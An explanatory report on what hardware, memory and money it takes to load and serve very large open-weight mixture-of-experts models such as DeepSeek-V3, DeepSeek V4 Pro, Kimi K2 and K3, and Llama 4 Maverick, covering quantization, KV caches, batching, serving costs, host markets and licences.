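# Who can run trillion-parameter open-weight AI models

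## What it takes to run a very large open-weight model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The parameters, or weights, are numbers that the developer adjusts during training, and they determine how the model turns input text into output text. Developers usually release little besides the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires. Licences also vary, and some restrict commercial use.

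The largest open-weight models of 2026 have between one and three trillion parameters. They are free to download, but few computers have enough memory to hold them. These models are sparse, which makes them cheap to train relative to their quality but awkward to run.

### Total and active parameters

A language model processes and generates text in tokens, each often a word or part of a word. A dense model uses all its parameters to process each token. In a sparse model, or mixture of experts, most of the parameters are in sub-networks called experts, and a small routing component selects a few experts for each token.

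DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a convenient example because the company described it in detail. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 61 layers, and 58 of them contain 256 experts each, plus one shared expert that handles every token. When a token reaches one of these layers, the router scores the 256 experts and sends the token to eight of them. The layer then adds the eight outputs, weighted by score, to the shared expert's output. The router chooses again at the next layer.

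The model therefore has 671 billion parameters in total, all of which must be stored, but only 37 billion of them are active, meaning that they process any one token. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) gives a layer-by-layer count that shows where the difference lies. Each expert has about 44 million parameters, and there are 257 experts in each of 58 layers, so the experts make up 656 billion parameters, or 98% of the model. A token passes through only nine experts in each of these layers, which accounts for 23 billion active parameters. The other 14 billion or so are in the parts that every token uses, chiefly the attention mechanism, which relates each token to the earlier ones.

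The amount of arithmetic per token depends on the number of active parameters rather than the total. Each active parameter requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, and an expert that the router does not select adds none. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, has fewer total parameters than DeepSeek-V3 but requires about eleven times as much arithmetic per token.

The memory required depends on the model's total number of parameters. The router chooses experts only when a token reaches the layer, and the next token will probably need different ones. With many people using the model at once, nearly all the experts are active at any moment. All 671 billion parameters therefore have to stay where the accelerator (the chip that does the computing, such as an Nvidia GPU) can read them quickly. Hobbyists do keep idle experts in slower memory, but the accelerator then spends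 most of its time waiting for data.

### The memory sum

The memory that a model needs is easy to estimate:

**bytes = (total parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8) + KV cache + overhead**

At 8 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3's weights take up 671 GB of memory. Accelerators usually come in nodes, which are servers that hold eight of them joined by fast links. A node of eight Nvidia H100s, with 80 GB each, has 640 GB, which is 31 GB too little for the weights alone. Eight H200s, with 141 GB each, have 1,128 GB, enough to hold the weights and leave 457 GB for everything else.

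The actual download is slightly larger than the calculated size. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) measured it at 687.9 GB. The difference comes from a 14-billion-parameter add-on, listed in DeepSeek's model card, that predicts an extra token ahead.

The KV cache is memory that stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a conversation, so that the serving software doesn't have to recompute them each time the model generates a new one. DeepSeek compresses these results to 576 numbers per token per layer. At two bytes per number and 61 layers, that is about 70 kilobytes per token, or 9.0 GB for a conversation of the maximum length, 128,000 tokens. Without the compression, the same conversation would take about 512 GB, roughly three quarters of the size of the model itself. The spare 457 GB on a node of H200s can hold at most 50 full-length conversations, or many more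 short ones.

Overhead covers working space and the serving software. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, a paper on what people need in order to use AI systems after their release, put the memory needed for inference at around 20% above the size of the model. That makes about 805 GB for DeepSeek-V3, well within eight H200s, which is also the hardware they recommend. At their price of roughly $32,000 each, the accelerators cost $256,000 before anyone has bought a server to put them in. (Their figure of 1.3 TB for the 8-bit model must be a slip. It is nearly twice the size of the published files and would not fit on the eight H200s; it is about what the weights take at 16 bits.)

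Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, which reduces the memory needed for the weights proportionally. At 16 bits, DeepSeek-V3 takes 1,342 GB, more than even a node of H200s can hold. At 4 bits, it takes 336 GB and fits on eight H100s with 300 GB to spare. Quantization also makes every parameter somewhat less precise, which can lower the quality of the answers by an amount that depends on the method and the task.

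Outsiders can save only so much this way, because developers have started to do it themselves. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in 8-bit arithmetic and supplied only 8-bit weights. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, went further with its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. The *Kimi K3* model card describes 4-bit weights and a late stage of training that accustoms the model to the lower precision. *Self-Hosting Guide* (Narahari, 2026), written for the computing marketplace Akash, puts the files at 1.56 TB and traces a widely repeated figure of 5.6 TB to people who had assumed 16 bits. The files are larger than the 1.4 TB the formula gives because Moonshot kept the attention layers and some other parts at higher precision. Halving Kimi K3's size again would require going below 4 bits, where quality is harder to keep, and even a community version at about 1 bit takes 594 GB.

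### What training cost, and what the figure leaves out

DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a variant of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The main stage, on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, took 2.664 million GPU-hours and less than two months. Extending the length of text the model can handle took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and final tuning took 5,000. The total was 2.788 million GPU-hours, which DeepSeek estimated would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

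Sparsity explains much of this. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed about eighteen times the arithmetic for the same text.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* notes, however, that the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure is GPU hours multiplied by a rental price, so it also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the cluster. V3 got part of its reasoning ability from another DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-R1, and the 5,000 GPU hours counted for tuning V3 can hardly include the cost of making R1. The $5.6 million is best read as the cost of repeating the final run for someone who already knows exactly how to do it.

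One company pays once to train the model, but everyone who runs a copy has to pay for memory for as long as the copy runs.

### Loading a model and serving it

The cost of running a very large model depends on what counts as running it. The minimum to load is the smallest hardware on which the model will start and answer. For DeepSeek-V3 at its published precision, that is about one node of H200s. People who accept heavy quantization and keep most of the weights in ordinary system memory need far less hardware. Narahari reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash, a later model with 284 billion parameters, produces roughly 11 tokens a second on a single RTX 4090 gaming card in a computer with at least 96 GB of system memory. GLM-5.2, a 753-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai, runs at 3 to 6 tokens a second on four such cards with 256 GB of system memory. That is fast enough for a patient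 person to use but too slow to sell as a service.

The minimum to serve is the hardware needed to answer many users at once at a competitive speed and price, and it is much larger than the minimum to run the model at all. DeepSeek ran V3 in units of 32 accelerators for reading users' prompts and 320 for generating replies. It acknowledged that units this large might burden small teams, and expected better hardware to ease the problem. These sizes reflect DeepSeek's own traffic and engineering, not a physical limit, and a single node of H200s can also serve many users at a higher cost per token. At the $2 an hour per accelerator that DeepSeek assumed for training, running one unit of each kind for a year would cost about $6.2 million, more than the published cost of training the model. Similarly, Kimi K3 needs at least one node of Nvidia's newer B300s to run, but Moonshot recommends 64 or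 more accelerators for production.

Most of the gap comes from batching, which means processing many users' requests together. To produce a token, the accelerators must read the active weights from memory and do a little arithmetic with each. For a single user, DeepSeek-V3 reads about 37 GB per token and uses each weight only once. DeepSeek found that memory access, not computation, limits its generating stage. If a hundred users' tokens share one reading of the same weights, each token accounts for only a hundredth of that reading, and the extra arithmetic uses circuits that would otherwise be idle. Sparse models need unusually large batches to benefit. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to only 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, so a batch of 32 tokens gives each expert an average of only one. DeepSeek describes batches of up to about 256 tokens per expert, which implies some 8,000 tokens in progress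 at the same time, a level of traffic that a large host has but an office does not.

A rented node costs the same whether it is busy or idle, so idle time sharply raises the price per token. Two H200s, enough to run DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost $7.70 an hour at Akash's listed rate in October 2026. Akash also sells access to the same model through an API, which lets software send requests to a hosted model, at $0.28 per million output tokens. Narahari calculates that the rented pair would have to produce 27.5 million tokens an hour, or about 7,600 a second, to match that price. The calculation leaves out the separate charge for input tokens, so the true break-even point is lower, perhaps much lower for someone who feeds in long documents, but it is still far more than one person could use.

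### The releases

Nine models released or announced between December 2024 and November 2026 cover the range. An asterisk marks a size calculated from the formula, and a dash marks a detail without a firm source.

| Model and developer | Weights published | Total parameters | Active parameters | Download size | Licence type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 688 GB | DeepSeek's own; commercial use allowed |
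| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | April 2025 | about 400 billion | 17 billion | about 800 GB at 16 bits* | Llama community licence |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | about 1 TB at 8 bits* | Modified MIT |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | by July 2026 | 1.6 trillion | — | — | — |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 27 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1.56 TB | Custom |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (Alibaba) | promised in July 2026 | 2.4 trillion | — | — | — |
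| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 15 October 2026 | 816 billion | 42 billion | — | Custom, with limited commercial terms |
| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral) | late October 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | — | Custom (as announced before release) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | by November 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1.56 TB | Custom |

Several of these models were announced as open-weight before their weights were released. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 before it published the weights on 27 July (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Until then, outsiders had to guess at its design. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* (2026) estimated 50 billion active parameters, less than half the number Moonshot later gave. Lv calls the licence a modified version of the MIT licence, a short and permissive one common in open-source software,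 but the model card names a separate Kimi K3 License, which sets conditions for large companies that sell access to the model.

Mistral, a French company, previewed Large 4 on 6 October. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported that Mistral planned to publish the weights three weeks later under its own licence, after testing with developers, security specialists and government authorities. Mistral then published the weights of a version with further training, as Stanciuc (2026) reported on 29 October in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8 Max three days after Kimi K3's launch and promised to release open weights later, so the table can record only a promise for that model.

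Some of the missing sizes can be narrowed down. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running the entire model across two desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each. Their combined memory is enough for the model's 816 billion parameters at 8 bits each, but not at 16. If DeepSeek V4 Pro stores its weights as compactly as V4 Flash does, it needs about 0.9 TB to hold them.

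DeepSeek-V3, Maverick and Muse Spark Open have fewer than a trillion parameters, but they are still hard for most people to run. At 8 bits, DeepSeek-V3 and Muse Spark Open are too big for a node of eight H100s. Maverick would fit, but few people have such a node. Parameter count is a poor guide to the hardware a model needs. Kimi K3 has more than four times as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3, but its files are only a little over twice the size.

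### Release and access

Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release from access, which debates about open models often conflate. Release is the developer's decision to make components of a system available, such as the weights, code or training data. Access is whether a particular person can use the system. They divide access into resourcing (the infrastructure and money needed to run the system), technical usability (the necessary skill, interfaces and licence terms) and utility (whether the system does what the person needs, for example in their own language). On this view, most people can be unable to use a fully released model, while nearly everyone can use a closed model with a free chat page. In early 2025, someone who wanted to use DeepSeek-V3 could spend $256,000 on accelerators or pay $1.10 per million tokens of output through an API. Using the API is much like using a closed model,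 except that companies other than the developer can offer it too.

The high cost of running these models can deter malicious users as well as students. But a malicious user who can afford to run one on their own machines can do so without anyone else monitoring their requests or cutting off their access. Using the model through a host costs less, and the host may be able to monitor requests.

*Beyond Release* does not try to measure how many people each barrier stops. Mozilla offers some evidence from a survey of 1,411 developers. High infrastructure or compute costs were the most common complaint about open models, at 27%, but security and compliance were close behind at 26%, and maintenance was at 24%. Developers who had given up on open models mentioned cost about as often as those who had stayed, but they mentioned operational trouble more often. The survey covers open models of every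 size, including many that run on a single accelerator, so it probably understates how much hardware matters for the largest. Still, it gives reason to doubt that memory is the only barrier.

Four groups face these barriers, and their hardware needs differ. A developer such as DeepSeek serves the model it trained. A host such as Together AI or Fireworks AI sells access to models that others trained. Both compete for customers on speed and price, so they need to meet the minimum to serve. An organisation may run a model for its own use on accelerators it owns or rents, often to keep sensitive data under its own control, and an individual may try one on a desktop computer. These last two groups can start with the minimum to load and add whatever their own traffic requires, but with few requests to batch, they will usually pay far more per token than a host's customers do.

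## DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V4 Pro: why serving at scale is cheaper

DeepSeek kept the cost of serving V3 low by passing thousands of users' requests through the same copy of the model at once. The company published figures for V3 and R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture, covering the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025. The hardware and prices are now out of date, but DeepSeek gave the traffic, the number of machines and the cost for the same day, so readers can calculate the cost per token.

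### Spreading the experts out

DeepSeek spread one copy of V3 over many nodes, an arrangement called expert parallelism. Each accelerator stores a few experts from every layer and runs them for the users of all those nodes. The simplest way to serve V3 is to put a whole copy on each node and add nodes as traffic grows, but each copy then serves only its own node's users, who are too few to keep 256 experts per layer busy.

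Each group of accelerators that generated replies had 18 nodes, or 144 H800s. Each accelerator held two routed experts per layer, the shared expert, and a copy of the attention weights. In the company's 2024 report, the group that generated replies had 320 accelerators, so the smallest complete system shrank from 352 accelerators to 176 in two months.

At each of the 58 layers that use experts, the accelerator that holds a conversation's KV cache runs the attention step and the router. It then sends the token's intermediate result over the network to the accelerators that hold the eight chosen experts. Those accelerators process it together with tokens from other conversations and send their outputs back. The first accelerator adds these up and moves on to the next layer.

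Spreading the model out also frees memory. By the parameter counts given earlier, three experts per layer and the attention parts take about 23 GB of an H800's 80 GB. That leaves about 57 GB for conversations, which allows the large batches that a sparse model needs. DeepSeek's nodes generated an average of 14,800 tokens a second, and each user received 20 to 22 a second, which implies that each node was working on about 700 replies at once. In a group of 18 nodes, each expert would then process an average of roughly 400 tokens per step.

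The accelerators would waste a lot of time if they had to wait for all this traffic between machines. DeepSeek splits each batch in two, so the accelerators can process one half while the other half's data is on the network.

Some experts also get more traffic than others, and an overloaded accelerator slows the whole group. DeepSeek therefore kept 32 extra copies of the busiest experts in each layer. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes using recent traffic to update the choice of which experts to copy, for example every ten minutes. Other software balanced requests and KV cache across the accelerators.

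### Separating reading from writing

A model can read all the tokens of a prompt together, but it has to write a reply one token at a time. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) estimates how this affects a DeepSeek model running on 16 Nvidia H20s with 64 conversations in progress. The accelerators do about 11 arithmetic operations for each byte they fetch from memory while writing replies, so their speed is limited by memory. That figure rises to around a thousand when they read prompts, and arithmetic becomes the limit. If the same accelerators do both jobs, a long prompt from one user can interrupt the replies to everyone else.

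DeepSeek used separate groups of machines to read prompts and write responses. Each reading group had four nodes, and each accelerator in it held nine ordinary experts and the shared expert for each layer. The published speeds imply that about 95 nodes were reading and 131 were writing on average that day. DeepSeek also saved the KV cache of earlier prompts on disk. When a new request began with text the system had already read, such as an earlier part of the same conversation, it could load the stored results. This covered 342 billion of the day's 608 billion input tokens.

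Outsiders soon got similar results. In May 2025 the team behind SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, rebuilt the design on 12 rented nodes of H100s. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second per node, about 50% more than DeepSeek's average. This shows that a capable team could reproduce the method from public descriptions within months. The copy wasn't necessarily faster, because the test used steady traffic and prompts of 2,000 tokens, whereas DeepSeek's figure includes quiet hours and conversations averaging about 5,000 tokens. vLLM, another open-source serving project, later reported 2,200 tokens per second for each H200, against about 1,850 for each of DeepSeek's H800s.

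### The day's costs and the theoretical margin

The service used an average of 226.75 nodes. At an assumed rent of $2 per accelerator per hour, it cost $87,072 for the day. It processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, so the total cost, including input processing, was $0.52 per million output tokens.

DeepSeek calculated that the same tokens would have brought in $562,027 at R1's prices, a profit of 545% on cost. This profit was theoretical because the company did not sell most of those tokens at those prices. V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and customers got a discount at night. Output tokens made up about $368,000 of the theoretical revenue, and V3's price of $1.10 per million would have halved that amount. The cost also included only the rent of the serving machines, not research, training or staff. Even so, about 15% of the theoretical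 revenue would have been enough to pay the rent.

DeepSeek also cut costs by moving some nodes to research and training at night, when demand fell. The service used 278 nodes at its peak. A company with no other work for them would have had to pay for all 278 around the clock, which would have added about 23% to the cost.

### One node with ten users

A small company could rent one node of eight H200s, which can hold V3, at the same $2 per accelerator per hour, or $16 an hour in total. If ten people use it constantly and each receives 21 tokens a second, the node generates 210 tokens a second, or 756,000 an hour, so a million output tokens cost about $21. At the same rental rate, one of DeepSeek's nodes for generating output produced a million tokens for $0.30.

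Part of that gap comes from DeepSeek's better way of serving the model, and part from the small company's lack of users. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) makes it possible to separate the two. It puts the throughput of the spread-out design at five times that of the ordinary method, which slices each layer's weights across the accelerators. By that ratio, a fully loaded node using the ordinary method would generate about 4,500 tokens a second.

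| Situation | Output tokens per second per node | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One node, ten users | 210 | $21.16 |
| One node, fully loaded, ordinary method | about 4,500 | about $1.00 |
| DeepSeek's writing nodes, average over a day | 14,800 | $0.30 |

Filling the node with users cuts the cost by a factor of about 21, and moving to DeepSeek's system cuts it by a further factor of 3.3. In dollars, utilisation accounts for about 97% of the difference. That share is smaller if the node starts out busier. With a hundred constant users, a million tokens would cost $2.12, and utilisation would account for about 60% of the remaining gap. If the ten users worked only eight hours a day and the company kept the node overnight, the cost would triple to $63 per million tokens.

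These figures are rough because the middle row combines results from different hardware and the table leaves out the time a node spends processing prompts. The node could also generate text faster for each of its ten users, which would matter if they ran software agents that could use the speed. But measurements on real hardware show the same general pattern. In tests of a DeepSeek model, *Faster MoE LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models* (2025) found that total throughput rose nearly twentyfold as the number of simultaneous requests increased from 2 to 768, with little gain after 384.

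Large batches, however, slow the output each user receives. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* compare a batch to a bus, which is cheap per passenger but slow because everyone waits at the shared stops. DeepSeek's users received 20 to 22 tokens a second in 2025, which is faster than most people read but slow for a program that has to generate thousands of tokens before its next step.

### Llama 4 Maverick: a model for one server

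Meta designed Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, to run on a single node of eight H100s, and published an 8-bit version for this purpose alongside the 16-bit one. At 8 bits, the model's 400 billion parameters take up 400 GB, which leaves 240 GB of the node's memory for conversations.

A company could therefore rent one common type of server and run Maverick without engineers who know how to split a model across machines or a fast network to connect them. Maverick also needs little computation, since each token uses only 17 billion parameters. This is because, in the layers that have experts, each token goes to a shared expert and one of 128 others.

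At launch, however, Meta estimated that Maverick would cost $0.19 per million tokens if spread over several machines and $0.30 to $0.49 on a single server, counting three input tokens for each output token. A single server would therefore make each token about 1.6 to 2.6 times as expensive. That difference is small compared with the cost of an idle server, and Maverick's design did nothing to keep servers busy. Because Maverick sends each token to only one of 128 experts, it needs 128 tokens in progress to give each expert an average of one, four times as many as V3 needs.

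Maverick was poorly received. Meta had advertised a high score on LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, but the version that earned second place was an experimental one tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked around 32nd, and LMArena said that Meta's approach had not matched what it expected from developers. Hosts such as Groq and Together AI offered Maverick within days, and Meta used Llama 4 in its assistant on WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. There is little public evidence of how many organisations ran Maverick on a server of their own, the use that best suited its size.

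### DeepSeek V4 Pro: hardware and Huawei chips

DeepSeek, by contrast, made its next flagship larger. It released a preview of V4 Pro in April 2026 and the final version on 13 August, both under the standard MIT licence, which lets anyone sell access to the model. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists 1.6 trillion total parameters, of which 49 billion are active.

The hardware needed to load V4 Pro grew much less than the parameter count. DeepSeek stores the experts at 4 bits, so one node of H200s can still hold the weights. At a million tokens, V4 Pro's KV cache is also a tenth the size of the one in its predecessor, V3.2. If the older design uses 70 kilobytes per token, that is about 7 GB instead of 70. The node would have space for around 30 conversations of that length, which is enough for a small team but far fewer than the thousands of requests that make a large service cheap.

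DeepSeek also changed expert parallelism to reduce the time spent waiting for data from the network. V4's software divides the experts into small waves and starts computing each wave as soon as its data arrives. DeepSeek measured speed-ups of 1.5 to 1.73 times for ordinary use. It tested the method on both Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips, but at first published only the Nvidia code.

Support for Huawei's chips matters because DeepSeek cannot buy the computing power it needs, according to *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026). The paper adds that Huawei has chips but no leading AI lab to prove that they work. In September 2026 DeepSeek released versions of its main low-level libraries for Huawei's Ascend chips. On 1 December it published the code that serves V4.1 Flash, a newer 552-billion-parameter model, on the Ascend 950.

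DeepSeek released operating figures with the code, as it had in 2025. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, reports that at 80% load each Ascend chip earned 117.9 yuan an hour (about $17) at off-peak prices, and each user received 138 tokens a second. Requests averaged 98,000 input tokens. An unnamed rival system, which the article tentatively identifies as Nvidia's B200 or GB200, earned 318.1 yuan per chip. These figures are revenue, not profit, and DeepSeek gave no cost per chip this time. They show that Huawei's hardware can run a large commercial service, though it takes about 2.7 Ascend chips to earn as much as one rival chip.

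### From price cuts to peak-hour pricing

In May 2026 DeepSeek made a temporary 75% discount on V4 Pro permanent (Zhang, *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*). Output then cost $0.87 per million tokens. Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more* reported that from 16 August the price would be $3.96 at peak hours and $1.98 at other times. The price of the smaller V4 Flash rose from $0.28 to $1.32 at peak hours, according to Fortune (2026).

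The peak covers seven hours of the Chinese working day, so the American working day falls entirely in the cheaper period. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) compares the scheme to an electricity market. The ten-user example implies that DeepSeek gains if some customers move their work to the night, when its chips are less busy.

The high price for V4 Pro lasted only four weeks. DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1 Flash on 10 September as better and cheaper, and from 14 September it sent all V4 Pro requests to the new model until a V4.1 Pro was ready. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026), output from V4.1 Flash cost $0.60 per million tokens off-peak and $1.20 at peak. Even the off-peak price was higher than the $0.28 customers had paid for V4 Flash until August.

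### Whether a permissive licence spreads hosting

The MIT licence lets any company compete with DeepSeek in selling DeepSeek's models. 虎嗅网's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) quotes leaked notes of a conversation with investors in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company set prices to recover its costs in ten months and that third parties could not match those costs. He thought few companies had the will and the staff to deploy the model as efficiently. Liang had an obvious interest in telling investors this, but the prices of early 2026 partly support his claim.

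At the rate Akash listed in October 2026, a node of eight H200s costs $30.80 an hour. At V4 Pro's old output price of $0.87 per million tokens, a host would have to generate about 9,800 tokens a second to cover that from output alone. If V4 Pro runs at about V3's speed, that is twice what a fully loaded node manages with the ordinary method, though within reach of the spread-out design. At the August prices, the host would need only about 2,200 tokens a second at peak times and 4,300 off-peak. Charges for input tokens would lower all three thresholds. The price rise made it much easier for another host to break even, although the licence hadn't changed. V4.1 Flash then launched at less than a third of V4 Pro's price, which reversed much of that gain.

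Other hosts were available at a higher price. In August, APIYI, a company that resells access to models, explained why it would charge DeepSeek's peak rate at all hours. Its *DeepSeek Moves to Peak/Off-Peak Billing* (2026) says that when DeepSeek ran short of capacity, APIYI covered the gap through BytePlus and Alibaba Cloud, which cost more and left it no margin. BytePlus belongs to ByteDance, so both alternatives came from very large technology companies. Independent hosts in China were small by comparison. SiliconFlow, the largest, had revenue of about $7.7 million in all of 2025, equal to two weeks of DeepSeek's theoretical revenue from that February.

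Liang's argument is weakest on software. SemiAnalysis describes thousands of hours of engineering to make V4 run faster, most of which went into the public versions of SGLang and vLLM, where any host can use it. A host outside China may also have better chips than DeepSeek. However, DeepSeek has kept some of the most valuable parts to itself. Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* that the December code leaves out the KV cache system, the separation of reading from writing, and the balancing of load between copies. These account for much of the 2025 system's low cost, and a competitor has to build them or take them from another project.

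A host can copy software more easily than it can find customers. When DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, also under the MIT licence, it invited companies with 2,000 GPUs and a storage cluster to get in touch about large-scale deployment (DeepSeek, 2026). DeepSeek's own service used an average of 1,814 accelerators on that day in February 2025. A host can run the model on fewer than 2,000 GPUs without DeepSeek's permission, but with only a handful of nodes and little traffic, it will find it hard to sell tokens at DeepSeek's price.

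Besides price, availability is a reason to use another host. Customers who had built their products on V4 Pro could no longer get it from DeepSeek after 14 September. They would have lost access to a closed model, but anyone with a suitable node can keep running V4 Pro and selling access to it for as long as customers want it.

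## Kimi K2: a market of competing hosts

Moonshot AI kept its K2 models at about one trillion parameters for a year, so a host with the hardware for one version could usually run the next. The original K2, released in July 2025, has 384 experts in each layer that uses them. K2 Thinking, which reasons before it answers, came out on 6 November. Willison (2025), in *Kimi K2 Thinking*, notes that Moonshot published it with 4-bit weights. K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026, and K2.7 Code, a programming model, followed in June.

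The licence placed few restrictions on hosts. According to the text Willison quotes, Moonshot added one condition to the MIT licence in July 2025: a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K2". Unlike DeepSeek, Moonshot did not undercut other hosts, and by 2026 several of them charged less than Moonshot did.

### From one node to 128 accelerators

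According to Hugging Face's copy of Moonshot's *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide*, the smallest standard deployment of K2 Thinking for conversations of up to 256,000 tokens is a node of eight H200s. The published weights take about 594 GB, because only the experts are stored at 4 bits. This leaves a little under half the node's memory for conversations. The original K2, at 8 bits, would have left only about 128 GB.

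The guide also describes a cheaper machine with two Intel processors and eight Nvidia L20s, which have much less memory. It keeps 200 of each layer's 384 experts on the accelerators and runs the rest on the processors. With 37 conversations in progress, it generates 46 tokens a second in total, or about 1.2 for each user. Two RTX 4090 gaming cards with nearly 2 TB of system memory can fine-tune K2 (train it further on new examples) at about 47 tokens a second, so a training set of ten million tokens would take two and a half days.

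At the other extreme, engineers from two open-source projects, Mooncake and SGLang, served the original K2 on 128 H200s that Nvidia lent them. According to LMSYS, four nodes processed prompts and 12 generated replies. The 12 nodes used expert parallelism and held 96 extra copies of heavily used experts, so each accelerator held five experts per layer. Each of these nodes produced 24,000 tokens a second, slightly more than the 22,300 that the SGLang team had got from DeepSeek's R1 on H100s.

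The engineers put the cost at about $0.21 per million output tokens, at $2.30 an hour for each H200, but that covers only the 12 writing nodes. Their test used prompts of 2,000 tokens and replies of 100. At that ratio, the four reading nodes could process enough prompts for only about 11,200 output tokens a second, while the writing nodes could produce 288,000. A host with such traffic would need many more reading nodes. Reading costs about $0.09 per million input tokens at the published speed, but with 20 input tokens for every output token, the full cost is about $2.04 per million output tokens.

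### The hosts and their prices

Counts of K2.6's hosts range from nine to 12, depending on the source and date. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6 (Reasoning) API 服务商基准测试与分析*, a comparison that the benchmarking firm published in October 2026, covers 11. The firm's *Kimi K2.6 (Reasoning) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, from late November, covers ten because Nebius had dropped out. OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards each request to one of several hosts, listed ten at one time and 12 at another. These lists only partly overlap, and together with an earlier list of nine from DeepInfra, itself a host, they name 20 companies, including Moonshot.

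Kimi K2 may have fewer independent operators than companies offering it. In its model catalogue entry *FW Kimi K2.6*, Microsoft offers a copy that Fireworks runs and warns customers that their data will leave Microsoft's systems.

The table gives the October results for the eight hosts with measured speeds. The blended price is for a million tokens, of which 70% are cached input, 20% new input and 10% output. Moonshot's price comes from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi*. A dash marks a missing price.

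| Host | Output tokens per second | Time for a 500-token answer, including reasoning | Blended price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius | 263 | 20 seconds | — |
| Microsoft Azure | 248 | 22 seconds | — |
| CoreWeave | 200 | 26 seconds | $0.58 |
| Parasail | 90 | 56 seconds | $0.61 |
| Moonshot | 83 | 62 seconds | $0.70 |
| Novita | 82 | 65 seconds | $0.61 |
| DeepInfra | 62 | 81 seconds | $0.60 |
| SiliconFlow | 28 | 176 seconds | $0.59 |

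CoreWeave and SiliconFlow charged almost the same, but CoreWeave was seven times as fast. Across all the hosts, the highest price was 2.2 times the lowest, while the fastest host was more than nine times as fast as the slowest.

These prices help explain why so many companies could enter the market. OpenRouter's K2.6 page, *MoonshotAI*, lists the busiest host's prices as $0.65 per million input tokens and $3.41 per million output tokens. (The host is very probably CoreWeave, since these prices and its cache discount blend to the $0.58 in the table.) A host that charges $3.41 and rents eight H200s at Akash's rate of $30.80 an hour has to generate about 2,500 tokens a second to cover the rent from output alone. A fully loaded node generates about 4,500 with the ordinary method, if K2.6 runs about as fast as DeepSeek-V3. A K2.6 host could therefore break even on a single busy node, without the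 engineering a system like DeepSeek's requires.

Larger companies with newer chips have much wider margins. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K2.6 on B200* puts the cost on Nvidia's B200s at $0.14 per million tokens, with prompts eight times as long as replies and 50 tokens a second for each user. At CoreWeave's prices, that mix would bring in about $0.96 per million tokens before discounts for cached input. However, the cost estimate assumes fully loaded machines and the hardware prices a very large cloud company pays. Older and rival chips cost more to use. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T — H200 vs MI325X Performance per Dollar* gives $0.32 per million tokens for H200s and $0.67 for AMD's MI325X, at 24 tokens a second per user.

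### Whether hosts run the model correctly

Two hosts can download the same weights and still give customers different answers. Each chooses its own serving software, number format and sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks each token. Each also has to format conversations exactly as they were formatted in the model's training.

In 2025 Moonshot published a test called the K2 Vendor Verifier because K2's performance was inconsistent across hosts and customers had no easy way to check it, according to Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025). The test focuses on tool calls, which are the model's requests to other programs, for example to search the web. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends Moonshot's own prompts to a host and compares the resulting tool calls with those from Moonshot's API.

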